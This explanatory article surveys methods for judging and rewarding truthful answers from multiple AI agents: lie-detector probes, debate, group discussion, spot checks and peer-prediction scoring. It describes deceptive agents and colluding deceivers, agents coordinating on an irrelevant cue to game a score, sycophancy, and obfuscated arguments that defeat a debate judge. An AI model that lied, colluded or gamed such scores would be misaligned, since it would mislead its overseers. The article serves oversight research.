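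*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines eight detectors of a related type, called *probes*, which are meant to detect lying from a model's internal activity. When three models played characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, many of the probes failed to flag the resulting falsehoods. Further tests showed that all eight tracked something other than truth, such as whether an answer followed instructions. The researchers also designed a new probe, which passed these tests.

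That study did not test detectors based on follow-up questions, but they could have a similar fault, since the one by Pacchiardi and colleagues was trained on models that had been instructed to lie. Its success with models that had learned to lie through extra training, without such instructions, is evidence against this. But that success was uneven, with scores ranging from 0.46 to 1.00 on five versions of one small model.

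### One person and two AIs

In practice, a principal may have no detector and only a few minutes to ask questions. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with a game at an Italian science festival. The player questioned two GPT-4.1 agents about a fictional incident, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. One agent had to be truthful, while the other could lie whenever it judged that lying would help. Neither agent saw the other's conversation. The player could ask each agent up to four questions before choosing which one to shut down.

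Players found the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. In about two thirds of games they asked both agents nearly the same questions, but this did not noticeably improve their results. Players who accused an agent outright were right only 50.6% of the time.

The game was a hard test of separate questioning. Since only one agent was lying, a mismatch could not show which one it was. The truthful agent had only a short written brief, not a real evening to remember, so a question about anything outside the brief could force it to improvise as the liar did. Detectives compare suspects who claim to have been in the same place, but these two agents had different stories from the start.

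The agents' style contained more clues than the players noticed. The deceptive agent hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful one, and was three times as likely to reply with questions. A simple statistical model using such features identified the liar in 75.6% of games. Candussio and colleagues could train that model because they knew which agent was deceptive in each game. A principal without such labeled examples wouldn't know which habits to look for, and a different AI model might lie in a different style.

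### Questions that give away the answer

Careless wording can lead separately questioned agents to give matching answers about something none of them saw. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) asked models about 1,000 popular films, then mentioned a scene with a reference to Hitler as though it existed. They estimated that about 12% of the films contain such a reference. GPT-5 confirmed the scene for 46% of films, and for 68% after the researchers pressed once more. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 4 were 8% and 9%.

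If the owner asks A and B about "the warning at midnight", both may confirm a warning that never appeared, and the owner would count this as a matching detail. Asking "Which warnings appeared, if any?" instead avoids supplying the answer. The owner can also test the agents by mentioning something false, such as a staff member who doesn't exist. An agent that claims to have seen this person active on Saturday night may not be lying about the cause of the loss, but the owner should give much less weight to every other detail it confirms.

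## Letting the systems argue or confer

The methods so far work best when the sources can't see one another's answers. The owner of the vanished records could instead have the agents debate or discuss the question. In a debate, one agent argues for change X, another argues for change Y, and the owner decides which case is better. In a discussion, agents A, B and C read one another's answers and revise their own, usually until most of them agree.

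A debate keeps the disagreement and gives the owner reasons to weigh, while a discussion tends to remove the disagreement, which was the owner's only warning that something was wrong. The names can mislead because researchers often call discussion "multi-agent debate", as *Debate or Vote* (2025) does.

### How a debate is meant to expose a lie

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Only one agent can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

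One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose an agent gives the wrong count of the primes below a million. The judge can't check a million numbers, but the agent must also give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If those add up to the wrong total, at least one of them is wrong too. The opponent names a wrong half, the agent splits it again, and after about 20 splits they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to check that a few counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

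This idea also has a formal version. If a judge can quickly check one statement x, a single agent can prove any claim for which a convincing x exists. With an opponent, the agent has to find an x that still convinces the judge after every possible reply y. Each further turn lets the judge settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues prove that, with enough turns and perfect play, a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs on the final step.

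Their only experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that saw just six pixels, which two agents chose while arguing for different digits. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% in a test that Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes as using random pixels.

The agents could choose which pixels to reveal, but they couldn't fake any. Irving and colleagues note that this is essential, because nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. The owner has the same problem if A claims that the lost logs showed the script deleting records at midnight and C denies it. A debate about the script's code would be more useful, because the code still exists. C could point to the line meant to protect live customers, A could describe a record that the line would miss, and an engineer could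 run the script on that record.

Many questions don't narrow down so neatly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the examples of choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy, where a debater may beat the right answer with a compelling lie. Debate therefore has to be tested on each kind of question to see whether it favors the truth.

### Judges who could not see the text

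*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that, in early tests, debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved people's answers to questions about long texts.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results with three rounds of debate and stronger models. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it before a judge who had not read the story. A program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly, so the debaters could choose misleading quotations but couldn't pass off invented ones as real.

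The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer. That answer is correct half the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model predicted a judge would like best. This made judges more accurate in debates, because it helped the side with the right answer more. It made them less accurate in consultancy, where a persuasive consultant with a wrong answer has no opponent to expose it. Selecting arguments this way doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a principal could do it too.

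These were favourable conditions. Khan and colleagues used only questions that everyone with enough time to read the story had answered correctly, so the text always contained clear evidence. One of the two answers was also always right.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was chosen at random. This is an easier test than beating a judge who answers alone, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see, according to a later summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues,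 2026). Kenton told Quanta Magazine that details as trivial as which debater spoke last could sway AI judges.

### Stronger debaters and human judges

People often come to a debate with an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to assess factual claims about it. The correlation between their judgments and the truth was 0.41 after a debate and 0.20 after consultancy.

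Carro and colleagues tested a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies argued for opposite claims, with three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each person judged only one debate and answered the question before and after reading it. AI judges did the same, and the figures below are for those not given a starting belief.

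| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The larger AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could not improve their accuracy much. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, ended up with accuracy close to chance. If an owner asks agent D to judge a debate between A and C, hearing both sides may therefore not help D.

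The result with human judges is encouraging but modest. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who heard a consultant, so only debate improved on what the judges already believed. But the debate group started lower and finished at 57.6%, about 9 points above the consultant group. With fewer than 100 people in each group, that gap could be chance, and 57.6% is not clearly better than a coin flip.

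Judges who had read a debate were more often right when they were confident. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had read debates and found that 61% of their judgments were right. Among judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, but only 28% of all judgments were that confident. A principal could act on confident verdicts and look for an independent check on the rest.

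### When neither side is right

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer and assigned a debater to defend it, which the owner can't do. If the true cause is a change that no agent has mentioned, the judge of a debate between X and Y will still pick one of them. Suppose the true cause is one of the two answers 80% of the time, and the judge then picks it 88% of the time, as the human judges did in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The judge will be right in 0.8 × 0.88, or about 70%, of cases.

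The arguments can also rest on an error that both agents share. For example, both might wrongly believe that moving records to a new storage format never deletes any. The agent defending Y is trying to refute the case for X, but it won't question a premise that it also believes. The owner may then treat that premise as settled because both sides accepted it. Using models from different companies makes this less likely, but the measurements of shared errors showed that it can still happen.

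If all the agents answer X, the owner can still assign one of them to argue for Y. That may turn up evidence nobody had looked for. The owner would learn less from a weak case for Y, since the agent may have failed to find the right argument.

### Judges who defer

A judge who thinks the systems know better may not really judge their answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

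On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Some said they had found nothing that contradicted the model and took that as support. Participants ended up right on 73–74% of questions. GPT-4 alone was right on 75%, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer.

A smaller experiment by the same researchers came closer to testing debate. GPT-3.5 alone correctly answered 75% of a set of two-option questions. People who could chat with it scored 69%, and people who also saw one argument for each answer scored 73%. The arguments may have helped a little, but people who saw them still did no better than the model alone.

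Recchia and colleagues point out that consultancy is easy to beat if the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. A real source normally gives its own best answer. They knew of no published test with human judges in which any method of this kind had beaten a leading model that chose its own side. This is the comparison that matters for a principal, because accepting a good source's answer takes no extra work.

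Deferring is safest when the source is honest and usually right, and most dangerous when the source has an incentive to mislead. The owner can weaken that incentive by randomly assigning which answer each agent defends and by using a judge who doesn't know which answer each agent originally gave.

### Arguments too long to refute

Debate has a more basic weakness, which is that a long argument can contain an error neither side can find. Suppose C argues in 100 steps that Y destroyed the records, and every step must hold. One step is false, but neither agent can tell which. B may know that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to show why. If B has to challenge one step, it can do no better than guess, a problem described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In this example, B would guess right 1% of the time.

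Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. If the owner accepts every argument that B can't refute, C can win with a false one, but if the owner rejects long arguments on principle, some correct answers will lose. The problem came up in an earlier experiment on debate without anyone planning it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the opponent's task. The *prover*, here C, still breaks its claim into steps. The *estimator*, here B, now only gives each step a probability of being true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a step and claims that its probability is too high or too low, and they debate that step in the same way.

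In the example, B can give every step a 99% chance of being true. Since one step in 100 is false, these figures are right on average, and C can't reliably pick out a wrong one because it doesn't know which step is false either. But a 1% doubt about each of 100 necessary steps is enough to leave the conclusion unproved. If no two steps can be false together, the doubts add up to a 100% chance that one of the steps is false.

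However, B can do the same to a correct argument. If all 100 steps are true and B takes one point off each, C can show only that a single figure is slightly too low. The method therefore works only for *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. For example, C might offer 100 tests of the storage move, any 80 of which would be convincing. If each test has a 99% chance of being sound, the expected number of faulty tests is one, and the chance of more than 20 is below 5%, even if the faults tend to occur together.

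Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument made of solvable steps can win. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power, whether or not the argument is stable. So when the method fails, it rejects a correct argument. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this. The theorem also assumes that human judgment on the last small question is reliable, so it does not cover judges who defer.

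### One round of discussion

In a discussion, agents exchange answers with no opposing sides and often no judge. *Debate or Vote* describes a procedure in which each agent first answers alone. In each later round, it reads the latest answers from the agents it is connected to and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote usually decides the final answer.

In the vanished-records case, A and B start with X and C starts with Y. In the second round, C sees that the other two agents disagree with it and switches to X, so the owner receives three votes for X. If C was the only agent that saw the warning about the storage move, the discussion has removed the best-informed answer.

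Even when there is no warning to lose, a unanimous answer after discussion is weaker evidence than it looks. If agents always adopt the majority's answer, they will always end up unanimous, but they will be right only as often as the first majority was. Three independent agents with 70% accuracy would be right 78.4% of the time after such a discussion, compared with 92.7% of the time when they agree without conferring. The owner would need to see their first answers to know whether they had agreed from the start.

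Discussion can help. Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that it could make models' answers more accurate, and *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) cites their paper, among others, in support of discussion. But comparing a discussion with a single model's answer mixes two effects, because the discussion also collects several answers and ends in a vote. To isolate the effect of talking, researchers have to compare the final answer with a vote on the first-round answers.

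Recent comparisons of voting and discussion mostly favour voting. In one, three models (GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B) answered 1,189 prediction-market questions with known outcomes, using the same search results. A confidence-weighted vote on their separate answers was right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model. When the models discussed the questions until they reached a consensus, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than that of any of the three working alone, because some models dropped correct answers after confident models argued for wrong ones.

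Carro and colleagues found the same among groups of AI judges. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 53.8% of the time when they voted after reading a debate, and 44.0% when they had to discuss it and reach a consensus. Both figures are low because the researchers had told some of the judges to hold false beliefs. For people, discussing the debate made almost no difference: accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

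### Why a right answer gives way

The pressure to agree explains much of the damage. In panels of three that didn't have to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their answer 54% of the time and majority judges 5%.

Panels of seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, a lone or outnumbered judge was more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, but the reverse was true in the panels of copies.

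Hu looked more closely at what makes a model change its answer. Hu gave a model a multiple-choice question, told it only how many peers had chosen a different option, with no arguments or evidence, and had it answer again. In one case, a model correctly answered that an ice cube melts in someone's hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, but switched when told that three peers had chosen the reverse.

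Hu points out that a change like this one, away from the first answer, is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. A safeguard that blocked harmful changes and allowed helpful ones would therefore have to identify which first answers were right, and a principal who had such a safeguard would have little need for a discussion.

The models' own signals, such as their stated confidence and internal activity, were only a partial substitute. Given one right and one wrong first answer, the best signal ranked the right one higher 64–89% of the time, depending on the model and the test. A filter based on confidence caught about 95% of harmful changes of answer, but only by blocking most of the helpful ones too. The reasons a model gave for changing its answer predicted whether the change was a mistake no better than chance.

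Hu then let groups of models revise their answers together. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the final consensus was right 71–100% of the time across runs when most members started with the right answer, and 0–32% of the time when most started with a wrong one. Groups often ended up confidently wrong on the hard questions. Neither increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents nor hiding the other agents' confidence made a difference.

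Even when these groups mixed different models, they scored below their best member in all three runs. This is compatible with the findings of Carro and colleagues. They compared mixed panels with the same panels' accuracy before discussion, and a discussion can improve a mixed group while still leaving it worse than its best member.

Hu's group experiments tested small open models on multiple-choice questions, so the numbers may not carry over to leading models that exchange full arguments. But the main difficulty would remain, because the owner sees a confident consensus at the end and can't tell whether the group started mostly right or mostly wrong.

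### A few true checks among many wrong reports

An independent check can reverse a wrong consensus, but the agents may also overwrite it. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, studies a shared record with 16 slots, each containing a report that is either right or wrong. At each step, an agent reads three reports chosen at random and writes the majority answer into a random slot. If a share x of the reports is wrong, the new report is wrong with probability

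3x² − 2x³

With 14 of the 16 reports wrong, the new report has a 96% chance of being wrong, so the mistake spreads. This tends to happen whenever more than half of the reports are wrong. If fewer than half are wrong, the new report is less likely to be wrong than the existing ones, and the record tends to correct itself.

If an engineer can check the truth and write it into a random slot, one check at a time does little, because the agents soon replace the correct report with a wrong one. Several checks in a row, with the agents paused, can push the record past the tipping point, after which the agents correct the remaining wrong reports themselves. On average, nine checks are enough to cross it. But the chance of a full recovery after nine checks is only 52%, because some checks land on slots that are already right and a record near the tipping point can either recover or return to the wrong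 answer. The engineer needs 23 checks to raise the chance to 95%.

Gupta also compared three ways of using 12 checks over 128 steps. The table shows the average share of reports that were still wrong at the end, first for agents that always copy the majority and then for two real models.

| When the checks happen | Always copy the majority | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 30% | 34% | 51% |
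| Spread out evenly | 69% | 60% | 42% |
| All at the end | 46% | 46% | 31% |

The calculation in the first column favours early checks. The results for real models are inconclusive, because there were only 18 runs for each combination and every difference could be due to chance. The calculation should apply best to GPT-4.1 mini, which copied the majority almost every time, while nano did so less reliably. Late checks also have a built-in advantage in this comparison, because the agents have no time to undo them before the final count. None of mini's late-checked records ended up entirely correct, compared with 11 of the 18 that were checked early.

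The process takes 23 checks only because each one corrects a slot chosen at random. Correcting a different slot each time would fix the whole record in 16 checks, and Gupta notes that a system that can copy one verified answer into every slot should do that instead. If an engineer establishes that the script in change X never ran on Saturday, the owner should pause the discussion, tell all three agents, and correct any shared notes before the agents continue.

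### What to record first

Before A, B and C see anything from one another, the owner should save each agent's answer, its confidence and the evidence it relied on, including which files it read. These records preserve the original vote and can show whether matching answers came from the same misleading note. If the owner wants to use the surprisingly popular rule, they must also collect the agents' predictions of one another's answers at this point.

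Each agent should also state in advance what evidence would make it change its answer. C might write that it would drop Y if a test showed that the storage move left every record intact. If C later switches to X without such a test, the owner has reason to suspect that it did so to agree with the majority. Hu tried a similar commitment and found that it exposed some harmful changes, though the evidence is preliminary.

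The first exchange should then contain evidence but no verdicts. The owner can show A and B the warning that C saw without telling them that C blames Y. If they change their answers, the owner can at least rule out that they were following C's vote. For each later change, the owner should note what the agent had just read and check that item directly where possible.

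## Rewarding truthful answers that nobody can check

Careful records help the owner judge what the agents report, but they don't give the agents a reason to report honestly. A reward might give them one. People are usually rewarded with money, but the reward for an AI system can be a score. Developers can use the score in training to make the system more likely to give high-scoring answers, or the owner can use it to decide which system to keep. But the owner can't tell which answers deserve the reward.

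*Peer prediction* is a family of scoring rules that work without an answer key. The owner scores a source by how well its answer helps predict other sources' answers.

### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme would reward agent A whenever its answer matched agent B's. Suppose that either X or Y caused the loss, and both agents know from past cases that there is a 90% chance that X did. Each agent inspects the system, and its finding is correct 80% of the time. The owner then asks both agents what they found.

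Suppose A's finding points to Y. X is still the more likely cause, at 69%, because it was much more likely to begin with. B's finding therefore has a 62% chance of pointing to X. A would have a 62% chance of being paid if it falsely reported X, but only a 38% chance if it honestly reported Y. The scheme rewards the expected answer, so the owner loses the unexpected findings, which are the most useful.

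### The peer-prediction score

Peer prediction corrects this by paying more for a match on an unlikely answer. It uses three roles. The source is the agent whose answer the owner is scoring, and the target is another agent that answered the same question separately. The predictor estimates how likely the target's answer was, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source's score is

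ln Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − ln Pr(target's answer)

The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict, and negative if the source's answer made it harder. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

In the example, A and B match on X so often that a match on X earns only 0.06 nats. A match on Y earns 0.39, and a mismatch loses 0.18. If A's finding points to Y, on average an honest report now earns 0.04 and a false report of X loses 0.04.

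The arithmetic is simpler if X and Y start out equally likely. Two agents that are each right 80% of the time then match on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²). Before seeing the source's answer, the predictor gives the target's answer a 50% chance. Afterwards, it gives the target's answer a 68% chance if it matches the source's and a 32% chance if it doesn't. A match earns ln(0.68 ÷ 0.5), or 0.31, and a mismatch earns ln(0.32 ÷ 0.5), or −0.45.

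| What the agents do | How often source and target match | Source's average score |
|---|---|---|
| All report honestly | 68% | 0.07 |
| The source alone reverses its answers | 32% | −0.21 |
| The source alone guesses | 50% | −0.07 |
| All reverse their answers | 68% | 0.07 |
| All give the same fixed answer | 100% | 0 |
| All copy an irrelevant shared cue | 100% | 0.69 |

The last three rows apply when the predictor has adapted to the agents' behavior. A lone liar loses because the predictor has adapted to honest answers. If every agent reverses its answers, the answers match as often as before, and each agent earns as much as it would for telling the truth.

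In the last row, which is the most troubling, the agents name X when the question's reference number is odd and Y when it is even. Their answers contain no information about the cause, but each answer perfectly predicts the others, so each agent earns about ten times as much as it would for answering honestly. Even if the predictor still predicted honest answers, they would earn 0.31 per question.

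The average score equals the *mutual information* between the two agents' answers, which measures how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about the other. Agents can raise the score by both basing their answers on the truth, or on anything else that varies from question to question.

### What the theorems guarantee

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used this score to rank and train language models. Their predictor, which they call an expert, is also a language model and can be much smaller than the models it scores.

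Their first theorem assumes that all the sources and predictors share a prior, so they start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honest reporting is then an *equilibrium*, meaning that no source can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives any source a higher average score. The proof relies on mutual information. A source can't make its answer more informative about the others' answers by distorting it, so distortion never raises the average score.

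This doesn't contradict the last row of the table, because the theorem covers only sources that alter their own answers, not the case where they also see a shared cue. "Honest" here means that a source reports what it believes, so the theorem doesn't protect against a mistake that every source believes.

Models trained on different data are unlikely to share a prior, and Qiu and colleagues call this assumption the biggest barrier to practical use. Their second theorem replaces it with a large pool of sources and predictors whose priors come from the same population and don't differ too widely. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, in that no source can expect to gain more than a small amount ε by lying. For n sources and m predictors, the theorem requires both n and m to be at least

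(16(I₀ + L₀) ÷ ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀) ÷ ε + |A| ÷ δ)

I₀ limits how strongly any agent expects two sources' answers to be linked, and L₀ limits how far the agents' beliefs differ. |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε and δ are both 0.05, and each question has four options, the formula calls for about 3,000 sources and as many predictors, or about 3 million of each for free text of up to about 1,000 characters. Qiu and colleagues present their experiments as support for the theorem, but their main training experiment used four sources and one predictor. That is far fewer than the formula calls for, so the experiment's success has to be judged on the measurements.

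### Repairing a model trained to deceive

For the experiments, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subject areas, from mathematics to law. They turned the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy.

To score an answer, they showed the predictor three earlier questions with both the source's and the target's answers, then a new question with only the source's answer. They calculated the probability the predictor assigned to the exact text of the target's answer, then repeated this without the source's answers. The earlier questions give the predictor some chance to adapt to how each model tends to answer.

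The four sources in the training experiment were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which had instructions to deceive. The predictor was SmolLM-135M, which has about a sixtieth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Using an AI judge's verdicts instead of these scores worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

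The result is impressive for such a small predictor, but the training removed deception that the researchers had just trained into the model. Peer-prediction training had little effect on a Llama model without that deception training. The result is therefore better evidence that the score can remove deception than that it can make an honest model more accurate.

### Does a weaker predictor work better?

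Qiu and colleagues make the surprising claim that peer prediction resists deception better as the capability gap between the sources and the predictor widens. They measured how well its scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones, using predictors with 135 million to 7 billion parameters and sources with 2 to 27 billion. AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5–20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked against models more than 100 times the predictor's size.

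Their explanation is that a strong predictor can often work out the target's answer by itself, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak predictor depends more on the source, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one hurts it more, which widens the gap between the two answers' scores.

Qiu and colleagues' more detailed results are less regular. In one test, the sources were an honest and a deceptive version of Qwen2.5-7B. The honest version scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5B predictor and 74% with a 7B predictor, but only 44% with a 3B predictor, worse than chance. Smaller predictors can work well, but a principal can't assume any particular one will. They suggest trying several predictors on a small set of questions with known answers.

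The score is also a weaker guide to correctness than to deception. With a 0.5B predictor, the correlation between a response's score and whether it was right was 0.19. With a 7B predictor it was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Ratings from a 7B judge had a correlation of 0.24 with correctness. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain why one was negative.

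When they averaged scores and accuracy within subject areas, the correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An owner should therefore be more cautious with questions of fact than with calculations.

### When several sources deceive

Both theorems concern a source that lies alone. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out collusion, and they report only preliminary results on it. They scored four copies of Llama-3.1-8B while varying how many were instructed to deceive. With a 7B predictor, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest copies, but when two or three copies deceived, the deceivers scored higher.

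A 360M predictor did better. Honest copies still scored higher when half the group deceived, and the results were mixed when three of the four did. Even then, a copy scored higher on average by answering honestly than it would have by deceiving. That is encouraging for training, which depends on whether a model gains by changing its own answers. It is less helpful to an owner who wants to use the scores to decide which copies to believe.

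The score might simply favour whatever resembles the majority. To test this, Qiu and colleagues used three honest and three deceptive models from different families, and again found that smaller predictors separated the two groups better.

In most of these tests, the deceivers were prompted to give false but convincing answers or trained on examples of them. One check used MisleadLM, a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, and found a similar trend. But none of these models was trying to beat the scoring rule, and the deceivers had not agreed on a lie. Sources that did either would be a harder test.

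### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

A predictor has to know how the sources' answers are related. In 2004 the economist Dražen Prelec proposed asking the respondents themselves. Under his *Bayesian truth serum*, each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. The score is the sum of two parts:

information score = ln(actual share giving the respondent's answer ÷ predicted share)

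prediction score = the sum, over all answers, of actual share × ln(respondent's predicted share ÷ actual share)

The predicted share in the information score is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, an average that multiplies numbers instead of adding them. The information score is positive if an answer is more common than predicted, the same comparison the surprisingly popular rule uses to choose an answer. The prediction score is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

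In the discussion of voting, 70 of the hundred agents wrongly blamed X. Those 70 predicted that 91% would blame X, and the other 30 predicted 80%. Under the truth serum, each of the 30 earns 0.94 and each of the 70 loses 0.40. Paying agents for agreement would have favoured the 70.

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium if respondents share a prior and the group is large enough. The size needed depends on that prior, which the owner doesn't know, so an owner with three agents can't count on the guarantee.

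### A truth serum against flattery

A developer can get a large group by sampling one model many times. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) did this to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adopt the user's opinion instead of the answer its own knowledge supports. They wrote 1,000 true/false questions, each with a statement of the user's opinion. For each training question, the model SmolLM3-3B produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction. They scored the responses with the truth serum and trained the model to make high-scoring ones more likely, without using the right answers at any step.

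On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user voiced an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Without the opinion, accuracy fell by 2 points, which could easily be chance. The model had become better at keeping its correct answers under pressure, but had not learned more facts. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the same reward would also preserve a model's wrong answers.

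The method did not significantly reduce sycophancy on these questions under an ordinary prompt in any of the four other models, all with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance may have affected the results. Conventional training on examples with known answers did slightly better on SmolLM3-3B, cutting the share of changed answers to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation.

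It's also unclear why the method worked. Without the prediction score, sycophancy rose by 24 points under the ordinary prompt. But training on the prediction score alone reduced sycophancy by 14 points, even though that score doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues couldn't explain this. They also tried other peer-prediction rules. One that gives a larger reward for matching on a rare answer worked about as well as the truth serum, while two versions of another rule without this extra reward didn't. They suspect that the extra reward is what matters.

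They also prove that a group can't raise its average information score by agreeing on a common rule for turning beliefs into answers. If all 64 responses give the user's opinion and predict that result with certainty, each scores zero. But if every response states the opposite of what the model believes, the scores are as high as for truthful answers. Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to avoid that outcome because an ordinary model starts out close to honest, and every mixture of honest and reversed answers scores lower.

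Giving unanimous answers zero reward is also a weaker safeguard than it appears. Once all the responses score the same, training gives no signal to change the model, so it stays unanimous. Training can even reward the model as it moves toward unanimity. If the answers have become uniform but the predictions don't yet reflect this, the common answer looks surprisingly popular. Two training runs ended with the model giving the same answer to every question. Such a model never changes its answer under pressure, so its sycophancy score looks perfect, and only a comparison with the correct answers exposed the failure.

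### Coordinating on a cheap signal

The irrelevant cue in the table is an example of a wider problem that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) identified in peer grading in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Students who mark one another's essays are supposed to judge quality, which takes work, but they can see an essay's length or number of grammatical mistakes at a glance. If they all mark by length, their marks will match, perhaps better than careful marks would. Gao and colleagues call such a cue a low-quality signal, and later researchers call it a *cheap signal*.

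They prove that no scoring rule can solve this in every case if it uses only the respondents' reports and doesn't depend on knowing how the signals are distributed. The proof considers two signals that respondents could report honestly in equilibrium, where reporting the first earns at least as high a score as reporting the second. For example, the first could be an essay's length and the second its quality. The rule uses only the marks, so the scores don't depend on which signal the marks came from. Marking by length then scores at least as well as marking by quality and saves the effort of reading, so every student is better off if they all mark by length.

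AI agents might rely on an easy signal, such as which change the project notes mention most often. They don't have to discuss it, because training can lead each of them to the same shortcut. An AI system may not mind effort as a student does, but a shortcut can still be easier to learn than a proper investigation.

The proof doesn't show that respondents will always find a shortcut. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported honestly under peer prediction, and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

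### Paying by spot check

Gao and colleagues propose adding occasional checks by somebody trustworthy, such as a teaching assistant. The respondent's pay depends on agreement with the trusted result if the answer is checked, and is a fixed amount if it isn't. They report that a peer-grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

For example, suppose the owner's engineer is always right, and an agent earns a reward of 1 when a check confirms its answer. An agent that investigates is right 80% of the time, and one that follows an easily obtained signal is right 50% of the time. If investigating takes effort equivalent to losing 0.03 of reward, it is worthwhile when the engineer checks more than 10% of the answers, whatever the other agents do, because at 10% the expected gain is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03.

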